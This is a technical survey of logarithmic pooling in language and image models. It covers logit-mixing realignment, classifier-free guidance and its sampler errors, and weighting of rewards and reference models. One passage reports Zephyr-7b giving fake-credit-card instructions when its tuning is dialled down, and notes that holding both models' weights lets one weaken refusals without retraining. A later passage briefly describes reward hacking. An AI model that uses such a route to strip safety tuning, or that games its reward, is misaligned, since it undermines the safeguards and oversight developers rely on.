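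These percentages make the method look more accurate than it is, because the scores hardly depend on β. Five of the six retrained SDXL models have PickScores within 0.0006 of one another. For λ below 1, DeRaDiff's average error was about 0.00036, while guessing 0.2311 for every target would have given about 0.00017.

The model tuned at β = 500 provides a better test. It had over-optimized its reward, and its PickScore was at least 0.0035 lower than any of the other five models' scores. Starting from this model, DeRaDiff came within 0.0011 of each of those scores.

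Manujith and colleagues also measured the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the visual features of two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike. The distance between images from a model tuned at β = 250 and images from the β = 2,000 model was 73.0, and DeRaDiff reduced it to 50.7. For a model tuned at β = 750, the distance fell only from 50.0 to 48.4. Each comparison used only 1,000 prompts, so sampling error probably accounts for part of the remaining distance. Manujith and colleagues acknowledge that an approximation can match a retrained model's scores and still produce visibly different images.

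The DeRaDiff paper suggests that results worsen above λ = 1 because the pooled variance may become invalid. This can't explain its results, since both models use the same variance, so the pooled variance is the same at any λ. Stepwise pooling and incomplete training are more likely causes. At λ = 2, DeRaDiff's PickScore dropped well below the starting model's, while retraining at β = 1,000 left the score almost unchanged. This could happen if retraining at the weaker penalty stopped short of its optimum.

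### How far extrapolation can go

Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*, derived the same identity using the score, the gradient of log density with respect to the sample. Taking the logarithm of the pool gives a weighted sum of the two models' log densities minus the log of the normalizer, which is constant and disappears in the gradient. The pool's score is therefore (1−λ) times the base model's score plus λ times the tuned model's score. The same weights apply to flow models, which learn the velocity that carries a sample from noise to data.

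To check the prediction, Jin and colleagues trained a flow model on a one-dimensional distribution with two peaks and tuned it at β = 0.3 with a reward that increased to the right. The exact optimum raises the right-hand peak's share from 30 percent to about 70 percent at λ = 1 and about 93 percent at λ = 2. Their samples closely matched the predicted curves at several values of λ, but this problem is much easier than generating images. For image models, they compared different values of λ with the original tuned model. That comparison can show whether extrapolation helps, but not whether it reproduces a model trained at β/λ.

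Moderate extrapolation helped. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, tuned to follow instructions about the number, color and position of objects, improved from 93.2 to 94.4 percent at λ = 1.4. A version tuned to render legible text improved from 88.6 to 93.0 percent at λ = 2.8, although its aesthetic score fell from 5.20 to 5.00. Another model was best at filling in missing parts of images at λ = 1.4. Jin and colleagues also used a model tuned to produce images with large file sizes. Its files were 1.35 times as large as the base model's at λ = 1 and 1.43 times as large at λ = 1.6, but only 1.37 times as large at λ = 3.

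Some of these models were tuned with GRPO, whose optimum is not the tilted distribution, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge. For these models, λ still controls the strength of the learned change, but β/λ is not the exact equivalent penalty.

Language models' output also got worse at high λ. Liu and colleagues tuned PaLM 2 to rewrite lists of arguments as prose without adding new claims. In one example, the model invented arguments at λ = 0.011, followed the instructions at λ = 2, and copied the list word for word, with stray characters, at λ = 5.

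They also asked Zephyr-7b how to make a fake credit card. It gave instructions at λ = 0 and advised against the idea at λ = 1. At λ = 1/6 it declined to condone crime but then offered a general overview. At λ = 10 it refused in garbled English. Anyone who has the weights of both models can therefore weaken the tuned model's refusals without training.

### Avoiding the cost of two models

DeRa roughly doubles the time and memory needed to generate text, because both models must process every token. DeRaDiff likewise runs two models at each denoising step. This overhead is small compared with the computation needed to search for a good penalty by retraining, since one SDXL tuning run took Manujith and colleagues about 336 GPU-hours. For long-term use, Liu and colleagues suggest finding a good λ with DeRa and then retraining once at the matching β. They also tried averaging the two models' weights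 to get a single model, but this performed worse than mixing logits.

In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead train a single model to imitate DeRa's next-token distributions. Their base model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which reasons at length before answering. The tuned model, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, was more accurate and reasoned more briefly, but had taken 3,800 GPU-hours to train. Training a model to imitate DeRa took only 200 steps for each λ.

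| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | Reduction in tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30.0 | 19.6 | 80.2 | 0 |
| Imitation, λ = 0.5 | 38.3 | 28.8 | 83.7 | 17 |
| Tuned model | 37.5 | 30.4 | 85.2 | 34 |
| Imitation, λ = 1.5 | 41.3 | 30.8 | 85.2 | 37 |
| Imitation, λ = 2 | 37.5 | 28.3 | 85.0 | 42 |
| Imitation, λ = 5 | 31.3 | 27.5 | 84.0 | 48 |
| Imitation, λ = 10 | 29.6 | 25.0 | 81.6 | 51 |

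Up to about λ = 2, the imitations were roughly as accurate as the tuned model and used fewer tokens. Higher values saved more tokens but lost most of the gain in accuracy. Zhu and colleagues also repeated the procedure by pooling the base model with the λ = 2 imitation, using λ = 2 again. By the identity, this should match a single round at λ = 4. The second round reduced tokens by 55 percent, more than a single round did even at λ = 10, so the additional training must have introduced other changes. A third round cut accuracy on AIME 2024 to 14.6 percent.

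λ can also be adjusted within one model. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, copy the model's first layer, insert the copy before the original layers and tune only the copy. To generate a token, the model processes the text with and without the added layer, then mixes the two sets of logits. This avoids storing a second full model but doubles the memory for intermediate results and slows generation.

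With Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 3.6 percent at λ = 0 to 24.4 percent at λ = 1 and 34.3 percent at λ = 2. DeRa, which uses two separate models, reached 36.3 percent at λ = 2. DeRa also did better with Qwen2.5-7B (58.0 percent against 50.3 percent), but worse with two smaller models. With the smallest, Qwen2.5-1.5B, DeRa at λ = 2 scored 9.9 percent, below the 15.6 percent of the fully tuned model it started from.

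Extrapolation also strengthened the unwanted effects of tuning. Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, fell from 82.2 percent at λ = 0 to 72.7 at λ = 1 and 65.5 at λ = 2. Its score on the second turn of conversations fell from 7.0 to 6.7 and then 5.6, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to tuning on single-turn conversations. Using λ = 2 for the first turn and λ = 0.3 for the second raised the second-turn score to 7.7.

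A negative λ reverses the learned change, because the pool is then optimal for the opposite reward. In *Flexible Realignment*, Zhu and colleagues tuned the added layer of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on short solutions. When they made λ negative, the model reasoned longer than it had before tuning, and its average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks rose by nearly 4 percent.

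## Classifier-free guidance in image generation

To train a diffusion model, developers add Gaussian noise of varying strength to real images, and a network learns the score of the noised images at each noise level. A sampler starts from pure noise and follows the score toward higher density in small steps as the noise level falls to zero. The DDPM sampler adds a little fresh noise at each step, while the DDIM sampler adds none, so the starting noise determines the DDIM sampler's image. With exact scores and small enough steps, both samplers reproduce the distribution of the training images.

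Users usually want an image that fits a condition c, such as a class label or a text prompt. A network can learn a separate score for each condition, but Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, note that sampling from this conditional model alone tends to give incoherent images that do not follow the prompt. Classifier-free guidance, which Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans introduced in 2021, also uses an unconditional model, which ignores the condition. One network can learn both scores if training drops the condition at random. At every step, the sampler then uses

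guided score = γ · (conditional score) + (1−γ) · (unconditional score)

A guidance scale of γ = 1 gives the conditional model. In practice, people use larger values, which make images match their prompts better but look more alike.

### The pooled target

As with realignment, the guided score at any single noise level is the score of a logarithmic pool. For clean images, that pool is

target(x) ∝ p(x|c)^γ · p(x)^(1−γ)

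By Bayes' rule, p(x|c) is proportional to p(x)·p(c|x), where p(c|x) is the probability of the condition given the image. Substituting this into the pool gives

target(x) ∝ p(x) · p(c|x)^γ

The guided distribution is a tilted distribution with the unconditional model as its base, log p(c|x) as its reward, and 1/β = γ. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (Chen, Xu and Bu, 2026) uses the matching objective, which rewards a high average log p(c|x) and penalizes KL divergence from the unconditional distribution. The conditional model is the optimum at β = 1, so guidance is the realignment formula with λ = γ. Reinforcement Learning Guidance applies the same rule to a base model and its tuned version.

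Suppose the condition is "dog". The unconditional model gives probability 0.2 to each of two clear pictures of dogs, 0.1 to a picture that could show a dog or a wolf, and 0.5 to a picture of a car. Let p(c|x) be 0.9 for each clear picture, 0.5 for the ambiguous one and 0.01 for the car. The conditional model then has probabilities of about (0.434, 0.434, 0.120, 0.012). At γ = 3, the target gives each clear picture 0.479, the ambiguous one 0.041 and the car about two in a million. The odds between the two clear pictures stay the same because their rewards are equal. With exact models, the target therefore loses variety only where images differ in how well they fit the condition.

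For γ above 1, the unconditional model has a negative weight, and the target is less diverse than the conditional model if the conditional distribution is narrower than the unconditional one. For example, if both are Gaussians with the same mean, and the conditional variance is 1 and the unconditional variance is 2, the target's variance is 2/(γ+1), which is less than the conditional variance.

Division can also leave the pool with an infinite total. This cannot happen with a discrete condition and exact models, because p(c|x) is at most one, so p(x)·p(c|x)^γ never exceeds p(x). Learned conditional and unconditional models may not satisfy this bound. For example, if they were zero-mean Gaussians with variances 2 and 1 respectively, the pool would be proportional to exp(−(1−γ/2)·x²/2), which is flat at γ = 2 and grows without limit away from the center at any higher γ. With a continuous condition,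 p(c|x) is a density with no upper limit, so even exact models can give an infinite total. Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, have to assume a finite normalizer at every noise level.

### Why samplers miss the target

Guidance does not sample from the target distribution, because the guided score at each noise level is not the score of the target with noise added. The density of a noised image is a sum, over all clean images, of each clean image's density times the chance that noise turns it into the noised one. Logarithmic pooling does not commute with sums, so pooling the noised distributions gives a different result from adding noise to the pooled distribution. Pooling token by token fails for the same reason.

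Bradley and Nakkiran exactly solve a case in which each "image" is a single number and both distributions are Gaussians centered at zero, with a conditional variance of 1 and an unconditional variance of 2. At γ = 3 the target has variance 0.5, so adding noise of variance 1 raises it to 1.5. Adding the same noise to the two original distributions gives them variances of 2 and 3, but pooling these noised distributions gives a variance of 1.2, because the inverse variance of the pool is 3/2 − 2/3 = 5/6.

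The DDIM sampler does not follow these pools either. When the noise variance is t, its samples have variance (1+t)^γ·(2+t)^(1−γ). At t = 1 and γ = 3 this is 0.89, below the pool's variance of 1.2. At t = 0 it is 2^(1−γ), or 0.25 for γ = 3. The DDPM sampler ends with a variance of (2 − 2^(2−2γ))/(2γ−1), or 0.3875 for the same γ.

| Guidance scale γ | Target variance | DDPM variance | DDIM variance |
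|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3875 | 0.25 |
| 7.5 | 0.235 | 0.143 | 0.011 |

Bradley and Nakkiran write that for large γ the DDPM variance is about twice the target's. Their formulas give about half, since the DDPM variance is roughly 2/(2γ−1) and the target's is 2/(γ+1).

In this example, the samplers' only error is in the guidance strength, because every distribution involved is a Gaussian centered at zero. DDIM at γ = 3 samples exactly from the pool for γ = 7, and DDIM at γ = 2 would sample from the pool for γ = 3.

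Bradley and Nakkiran's next example has no such remedy. Two equally common classes have Gaussian distributions with means of −3 and 3 and variances of 1. The classes barely overlap, so p(c|x) is close to 0 or 1 almost everywhere, and the target nearly equals the conditional distribution at any γ above 1. At high noise levels, however, the classes merge, and guidance pushes samples away from the other class. DDPM and DDIM both produce samples with a shifted mean, and DDIM's are also lopsided. Chen, Xu and Bu found a similar mismatch in two dimensions. At γ = 5, guided samples formed overly narrow clouds, and some landed where the original data had low density, although the target's mean had moved only slightly.

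Jiang and Ma derive an exact expression for what guided DDIM samples:

sampled(x) ∝ target(x) · exp(−½·γ(γ−1)·D(x))

Here D(x) adds up the squared difference between the conditional and unconditional scores along the path that ends at x, weighted by the rate at which noise enters the process. For γ above 1, an image loses probability if its path crosses regions where the two scores differ greatly. In the first Gaussian case at γ = 3, D(x) is x²/3, so the correction factor is exp(−x²). The target is also proportional to exp(−x²), so multiplying it by the correction factor reduces the variance from 0.5 to 0.25. For a real image model, computing D(x) requires following the whole path for each image.

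### A predictor and a corrector

Bradley and Nakkiran also found what the guided DDPM sampler does in place of sampling from the pool. Write s(x|c) and s(x) for the conditional and unconditional scores. The guided score splits into two halves:

γ·s(x|c) + (1−γ)·s(x) = ½·s(x|c) + ½·[(2γ−1)·s(x|c) + (2−2γ)·s(x)]

DDIM uses half as much of the score as DDPM, so the term ½·s(x|c) gives an ordinary, unguided DDIM step for the conditional model. This step is the predictor, which moves the sample to a lower noise level. The rest of the score, together with DDPM's fresh noise, makes up one step of Langevin dynamics, a method that follows a score while adding random noise. Repeated often enough at one noise level, Langevin steps converge to the distribution with that score. Here the Langevin step is the corrector, which moves the sample toward the pool of noised distributions with a guidance scale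 of 2γ−1 instead of γ. The equivalence holds in the limit of small steps.

At γ = 3, the corrector's guidance scale is 5, and the clean pool at that scale has variance 1/3 in the Gaussian example. The sampler's variance of 0.3875 is slightly higher because a single Langevin step per noise level does not fully converge. The result also explains the factor of about one half at large γ, since the pool at 2γ−1 has variance 1/γ.

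On SDXL, the predictor-corrector version produced images that looked similar to those from ordinary guidance at the matching scale. More Langevin steps tended to improve image quality, and with enough of them the model sometimes produced good images at γ = 1. The theorem covers only DDPM, although DDIM is more common with guidance.

### A closed form for several kinds of image

Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, study deterministic guidance when images that fit the condition fall into several clusters. Simple models of guidance usually make the unconditional distribution a mixture and let the condition select one component. Pfrommer and colleagues reverse this. Their conditional distribution is a mixture of Gaussians, and their unconditional distribution is a single Gaussian that roughly covers it, because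 trained unconditional models produce much worse images than conditional ones. For the mathematics to work, all the Gaussians must share one covariance, and the cluster centers must lie equally far from the unconditional mean, with distances measured relative to that covariance. The guided density is then

sampled(x) ∝ magnified(x) · exp(−(γ−1)/(2γ) · ‖z(x)‖²)

The magnified distribution is the conditional mixture with its centers γ times as far from the unconditional mean and its covariance γ times as large. The vector z(x) is the starting noise from which the guided sampler reaches x. If the starting noise had γ times its usual variance, the sampler would produce exactly the magnified mixture. Ordinary starting noise has less variance, so images that require a large z(x) become rarer, and the density shifts toward the image that the sampler makes from zero noise. Guidance thus exaggerates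 the features that distinguish each cluster from the average image and also draws samples toward one typical image.

For example, suppose the conditional distribution has equal peaks at −3 and 3, each with variance 1, and the unconditional distribution has mean 0 and variance 1. At γ = 3, the pooled target has peaks very close to −9 and 9, each with variance 1. The formula gives the positive samples a median of about 8.1, with the middle 68 percent between 6.7 and 9.4. These samples are less extreme and more spread out than the target's positive peak, whereas in Bradley and Nakkiran's Gaussian case the samples were narrower than the target.

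Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, for any γ, the exponential factor falls off no faster than a Gaussian with the shared covariance, and conclude that collapse toward the zero-noise sample is bounded. This bound does little to preserve rare clusters, because magnification moves the clusters apart as γ grows. If the two peaks hold 30 and 70 percent of the conditional distribution, the smaller one gets 18 percent of samples at γ = 3 and 6 percent at γ = 9 in the same one-dimensional calculation, and its share approaches zero as γ increases. Its share falls even faster under the pooled target, to 7 percent at γ = 3 and 0.05 percent at γ = 9.

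Pfrommer and colleagues tested the predictions on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX-Klein-9B, which take text prompts, and on models they trained on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. Starting from exactly zero often produced images full of artifacts, because the networks had not been trained on such an input. They instead removed only the low frequencies from the starting noise, which erases its coarse layout.

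As γ rose, each cluster moved along the predicted direction and showed no net movement along random ones. This is weak evidence, because the predicted direction was defined partly by where the cluster ended up at γ = 12. The change in the clusters' shape is more convincing. With every cluster rescaled to the same mean and variance, high guidance still left a longer tail on the side nearer the overall average, as the formula predicts.

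They also chose prompts for which FLUX-Klein-9B's images split almost evenly between two types at γ = 1, such as a subject facing left or right. They used the same 512 starting noises at each scale. As γ rose, the type seen in the zero-noise image became more common, but some images of the other type remained. A nearly even split is a mild test of whether variety survives. In the one-dimensional model, a peak with 45 percent of the distribution would have 33 percent at γ = 12, while a peak with 10 percent would fall to about five in a million.

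Pfrommer and colleagues acknowledge that a shared covariance is unrealistic, because unconditional images should vary more than conditional ones. Their account also depends on unconditional models remaining poor.

### Sampling from the pool itself

Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, change the procedure so that it does sample from the pool. They run many copies of a guided stochastic sampler at once and give each copy a log weight. Over a short time dt, this weight grows by

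½·σ²·γ(γ−1)·‖s(x|c) − s(x)‖²·dt

where σ² is the noise rate. The procedure repeatedly duplicates copies with high weights and discards copies with low ones. Since the weights grow where the two scores disagree, they restore probability to images that ordinary guidance makes too rare. With exact scores and small steps, the surviving copies approach the pooled target as their number increases. The sampler has already computed both scores, so the weights add almost no work for each copy, and the expense lies in running so many copies.

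Skreta and colleagues tested the method on SDXL with eight prompts, each describing two objects in different colors. They generated 16 images per prompt. In the table, the CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt, ImageReward predicts human preferences, and GenEval uses object detection to check whether the image contains what the prompt describes.

| Method | γ | Copies per image | CLIP score | ImageReward | GenEval |
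|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guidance | 7.5 | 1 | 36.71 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| Corrected | 5.5 | 64 | 36.72 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Corrected, reduced weights | 5.5 | 64 | 37.85 | 1.13 | 0.28 |

The weights vary so much that a few copies take over, and a whole batch ends as nearly identical images. Skreta and colleagues therefore kept one image from each batch of 64 and ran a new batch for the next. In another version, they divided the weights by a constant and resampled only during part of the process, after which a batch of 1,024 copies gave about 16 distinct images. With reduced weights, the procedure no longer corrects fully toward the pool, so the version with the highest scores is also less faithful to the stated target. Ordinary guidance did not get 64 attempts per image and used a different guidance scale, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of reaching the pool from that of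 extra computation.

Selecting among finished images can reach the same target. *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* (Jiao, Chen and Li, 2025) proposes drawing N images from the conditional model and keeping one at random, with probability proportional to p(c|x)^(γ−1). The distribution of the kept image approaches the pool as N grows. One can estimate p(c|x) from how much better the conditional model denoises the image than the unconditional model does. This method only reweights images that the conditional model produces, so N must be very large if the images that best fit c are rare. The paper reports no experiments.

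### Learning the guidance weights

Another approach uses less compute by keeping a single sampler and varying γ over the noise levels. Chen, Xu and Bu learn one value for each step by minimizing the KL divergence from the sampler's actual distribution to the pooled target. This is the same penalized objective, restricted to distributions that a guided sampler can produce. They estimate it from sampled paths and both models' scores, because the sampler provides no explicit density. With one model trained on ImageNet and with SDXL, the learned schedules matched or improved on constant guidance in balancing fit to the condition against closeness to the original data. Each image still takes only one run, but the output distribution can only get as close to the pooled target as a guided sampler allows.

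In *Learn to Guide Your Diffusion Model*, Galashov, Pokle and colleagues (2025) aim for the true conditional distribution instead of the pool. They add noise to a real image, remove some of the noise with guidance, and compare the result with the same image at the lower noise level. They keep the diffusion model fixed and train a small network that takes the condition and both noise levels and outputs the guidance scale that makes the two match best.

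On small ImageNet pictures, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID, lower is better) between generated and real images was 4.46 at γ = 1 and 2.40 at a constant γ of 1.25. Using γ = 1.95 only at intermediate noise levels reduced it to 2.11, and the learned weights reduced it to 1.99. The best weights varied widely between classes. The network learned to use no guidance for the prairie chicken, while the paintbrush needed the most.

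They also trained a text-to-image model with about a billion parameters and tested it on captions from the COCO dataset. They replaced the unconditional model with the same model prompted with a fixed list of undesirable qualities, such as "blurry".

| Guidance | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| None (γ = 1) | 24.74 | 0.278 |
| Constant, γ = 8.5 | 31.2 | 0.306 |
| Learned | 18.01 | 0.295 |
| Learned, with CLIP score as a reward | 28.37 | 0.306 |

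The learned weights gave the most realistic set of images but matched prompts less well than strong constant guidance. Adding the CLIP score as a reward removed that difference, but also most of the improvement in FID.

Jiang and Ma compute their guidance schedule from the formula for the sampler's error, but do not try to remove that error. Constant guidance has far more influence at high noise levels, because the noise rate in their equation varies about a hundredfold. Their schedule evens out this influence and also weakens guidance at very low noise, where errors in the learned scores matter most. On three versions of Stable Diffusion, it reduced the oversaturated colors that strong guidance causes and improved the balance between diversity and quality.

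### Whether the pooled target is worth reaching

A little guidance often makes generated images more like real ones. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that the FID of DiT-XL/2, an ImageNet model, fell from 9.62 without guidance (γ = 1) to 2.27 at γ = 1.5. If the conditional model were exact, it would reproduce the real distribution at γ = 1, and guidance could only move the output away from it. Galashov and colleagues infer that guidance corrects errors in the learned model. Since ordinary guidance already does this well, they suggest that a compute-intensive correction toward the pool may be unnecessary.

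Bradley and Nakkiran distinguish two ways guidance could improve images. It could improve the ideal distribution, for instance by favoring clear pictures over the cluttered ones common in web data. It could also bring a real sampler closer to its ideal version. In one of their simulations, a small network learned accurate scores only near the largest cluster, and guidance kept samples in that region. The pool describes only the ideal distribution, so a sampler that matches it more exactly may not preserve the second benefit.

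When the aim is a stronger match to the prompt, the case for the exact pool depends on how accurate the unconditional model is. Among distributions with the same average log p(c|x), the exact pool has the smallest KL divergence from the unconditional distribution. In Chen, Xu and Bu's two-dimensional example, the pool stays closer to the original data than ordinary guidance does at a similar fit to the condition. But the guarantee assumes that the ratio p(x|c)/p(x) measures how well an image fits the condition. If the unconditional model is blurry, the ratio is also high for any detail that this model failed to learn, and the exact pool can eliminate a less common kind of image sooner than ordinary guidance, as it did with the 30 percent peak.

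Users also choose γ by judging images from uncorrected samplers, so a common setting such as 7.5 has no special meaning as a weight in the pool. A fair test on large models would compare corrected and uncorrected samplers at the same average fit to the prompt and the same amount of compute, instead of at the same γ.

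## Pooling several models and rewards with fitted weights

Guidance and realignment each pool two distributions. Developers often have more to combine, such as separate rewards for accuracy and politeness, or several models with different strengths. The pooling formula allows any number of members, so the difficulty is choosing their weights.

### Adding rewards

If a developer trains on the sum of two rewards, each contributes its own tilt:

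π0(x)·exp((r₁(x) + r₂(x))/β) = π0(x)·exp(r₁(x)/β)·exp(r₂(x)/β)

Because the order of multiplication doesn't matter, tuning to the optimum on one reward and then on the other gives the same distribution in either order, provided that the second round measures its KL penalty from the model the first round produced. If it measures the penalty from π0 instead, the second optimum does not depend on the reward used in the first round.

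By the odds rule, two outputs with the same total reward keep the odds they had relative to each other under the base model, whatever their individual scores. If politeness and accuracy have equal weight, a reply that scores 2 for politeness and 0 for accuracy gets the same tilt as one that scores 1 for each. To prevent a high score on one reward from making up for a low score on another, a developer needs a threshold on each reward instead of a sum.

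The scale of each reward also matters. Adding a constant to a reward doesn't affect the pooled distribution, but multiplying the reward by ten gives it ten times the weight. Suppose an accuracy reward separates right from wrong answers by 0.1, while a politeness reward separates polite from rude ones by 1. At β = 0.5, accuracy changes the odds by a factor of 1.2 and politeness by a factor of 7.4. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes this problem for rubrics, which are lists of written criteria that a language model uses to grade replies. Even if the grader correctly separates replies that meet each criterion from those that don't, the gap in scores can be larger for some criteria, which then have more influence than others with the same weight.

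Adding two rewards that measure the same thing counts it twice. Suppose the base model is equally likely to give a correct but curt reply and a wrong but polite one. Correctness earns 1 point and politeness earns 0.8. At β = 0.5, the correct reply becomes 1.5 times as likely as the polite one. If a second reward for politeness adds another 0.8, the polite reply earns 1.6 points and becomes 3.3 times as likely as the correct one.

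*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) illustrates the same error in a rubric with equal weights. One answer explained both the benefits and the drawbacks of longer hours. A less informative answer scored higher because its recommendation satisfied three overlapping criteria.

*MatrixReward* (2026) reduces the weight of criteria that correlate with others. It multiplies each criterion's variation across the current replies by the sum, over the other criteria, of one minus the correlation. For two identical criteria and one unrelated criterion, all equally variable, this gives weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, which removes the double counting exactly. Adding a second unrelated criterion makes the correction only partial, because the identical pair gets 0.4 in total while the other two get 0.3 each. Correlated criteria may also measure different qualities, as when accuracy and clarity rise together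 in one batch of replies. The method therefore combines these weights with separate judgments of each criterion's importance.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits criteria during training so that the model can't rely too heavily on any one of them. If three criteria repeat a requirement and each has a 50 percent chance of omission, all three are omitted together only 12.5 percent of the time. The method therefore groups similar criteria and omits each group as a block. Omitting the block removes the requirement entirely, but the requirement still counts three times whenever the block stays in.

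### Several reference models

A developer can also penalize divergence from several reference models at once. With weights that sum to one, the objective is

(average of r(x) under π) − β·[w₁·KL(π‖π₁) + … + wₖ·KL(π‖πₖ)]

As with any ordinary logarithmic pool, the bracketed sum equals the KL divergence from π to the references' pool, plus a constant. The pool therefore replaces π0 in the tilted distribution:

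π(x) ∝ π₁(x)^w₁ · … · πₖ(x)^wₖ · exp(r(x)/β)

*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) presents this as the first exact solution. Earlier work maximized a lower bound on the objective, and this approximation replaces the pool with a weighted harmonic mean. For the references (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.5, 0.4), with equal weights and a constant reward, the exact optimum is (0.264, 0.264, 0.472), while the harmonic mean gives (0.227, 0.227, 0.545). The approximation penalizes disagreement between the references more heavily than the objective requires.

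The paper recommends multiple references partly to broaden a model's perspective. But under the usual penalty, the tuned model can produce only texts that all the references can produce, so adding a reference can shrink this set but never enlarge it. As the paper notes, swapping the arguments of each KL term replaces the logarithmic pool with a linear one, which can produce any text that at least one reference can produce. The swap may require more data. With n human comparisons for learning the reward, the paper's bound on the shortfall in the penalized objective shrinks as 1/n for the usual penalty but only as 1/√n for the swapped one.

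### Raising one model to a power

A pool can also consist of one model with a weight α above 1. The result is a power distribution, proportional to π0(x)^α, that is a sharpened version of the model. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, point out that this distribution is the optimum of KL-penalized training when the reward is the model's own log-probability, with α = 1 + 1/β.

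Lowering a language model's sampling temperature also raises probabilities to a power, but it does so one token at a time. Suppose a text starts with token A or token B, each with probability 0.5. Only one text can follow A, while ten equally likely texts can follow B. Sharpening each token's probabilities with α = 4 leaves A and B equally likely. Sharpening the probabilities of whole texts makes A 1,000 times as likely as B, because each of the ten texts that start with B is a tenth as likely as the one that starts with A. Tomihari and Sato prove more generally that, compared with low-temperature sampling, the power distribution favors tokens that leave fewer plausible continuations.

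Sharpening improves answers only if more probable answers tend to be better. Tomihari and Sato show that, as α increases, the average true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the true reward and the log-probability. If a model's most probable answer to a question is a common misconception, a higher α makes the model give that answer more often.

They tested this on 500 competition mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy was 50.8 percent with ordinary sampling, 68.3 percent with a low temperature, and 71.4 percent with an approximate sampler for the power distribution at α = 4. Sharpening each token's distribution with a low temperature thus provided most of the gain on this task, although it does not target the power distribution. They also trained the model on samples from the power distribution for 500 other problems. The trained model scored 64.3 percent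 with ordinary sampling and 72.2 percent at low temperature, without the slow sampler.

### Fitting the weights to trusted labels

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, combine a power of the base model with a reward tilt. They identify the result as a logarithmic opinion pool, the statisticians' name for a logarithmic pool, and extend it to any number of generative models and reward models:

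pool(x) ∝ exp(w₁·s₁(x) + … + wₘ·sₘ(x))

Here s(x) is the log-probability of x under a generative model, or its reward under a reward model. The weights can be any real numbers. A large positive weight sharpens a reliable member, a weight near zero nearly removes a weak one, and a negative weight reverses the ranking of one that tends to be wrong. Wang and colleagues call this a sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, or SLOP.

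Exact sampling from this pool is impractical, so they resample instead. They draw n replies from the first model, score each reply with every member, and select one with probability proportional to

exp(w₁·s₁(x) + … + wₘ·sₘ(x) − s₁(x))

The last term is needed because generating the replies with the first model already gives that model a weight of 1. The error, measured as the KL divergence from the pool to the resampled distribution, shrinks in proportion to 1/n but can still be large. For example, if the pool favors a reply that the first model generates once in a million attempts, that reply will almost never be among 200 candidates.

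Wang and colleagues fit the weights on a small set of prompts for which they have trusted scores, such as questions with known answers. They generate candidate replies and record each reply's trusted score and its score from every member. All weights start at 1. The algorithm calculates each candidate's chance of selection, uses these chances to average the trusted scores, and adjusts the weights by gradient ascent to raise the average. The models don't change, and later prompts need no trusted scores. An optional penalty on the squared weights keeps them finite. Without it, the weight of a member that always ranks correct answers above wrong ones would keep growing.

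This procedure also handles exact duplicates. If two rewards are identical, the pool depends only on the sum of their weights, so the algorithm fits that sum. Both weights start at 1 and receive the same updates, so each ends at half the sum.

#### A reward that is often wrong

Wang and colleagues first tested the method on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions with images. They paired LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, with an artificial reward that favored the correct answer at a chosen rate and a wrong answer otherwise. The model could reply only with the letter of an answer, which let the researchers sample from the pool exactly. They fitted the two weights on 200 questions and tested them on 4,041 others.

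The model alone was 63.4 percent accurate, or 66.1 percent when it always gave its most likely answer. With a highly accurate reward, the fitted weight on the model was close to zero, since following the reward was enough. With moderately accurate rewards, the model's weight was larger, and the pool generally did better than either the model or the reward alone.

When the reward's accuracy was below about 40 percent, roughly the accuracy of random guessing, the fitted reward weight was negative and improved the results. A reward that does worse than chance is evidence against the answer it favors. For example, suppose the model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a reward that is nearly always wrong assigns 1 to the first answer and 0 to the others. A weight of −3 changes the probabilities to about 0.05, 0.57 and 0.38. When Wang and colleagues allowed only nonnegative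 weights, the fitted reward weight dropped to zero and the pool lost this information.

This only mildly tests protection against reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in its reward. The questions had at most five possible answers, which left little room to search for an output with an unusually large reward error. A negative weight also becomes harmful if the reward is more accurate on new prompts than during fitting.

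#### Four models on school mathematics

The second test pooled four language models on the GSM8K mathematics questions, using 200 questions to fit the weights and 1,119 for evaluation. Each model in turn generated up to 200 candidate answers per question, and all four scored them. The scores were log-probabilities averaged over tokens to avoid favoring short answers.

| Model generating the answers | Its accuracy alone (%) | Weight on Gemma-3-1B | Weight on Qwen2-1.5B | Weight on Qwen3-0.6B | Weight on Phi-3.5-mini |
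|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | −0.038 | 2.55 | 10.2 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | −9.44 | −2.36 | 1.94 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | −3.55 | 12.7 | 17.0 | 17.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 4.65 | 6.81 | 6.12 | 8.82 |

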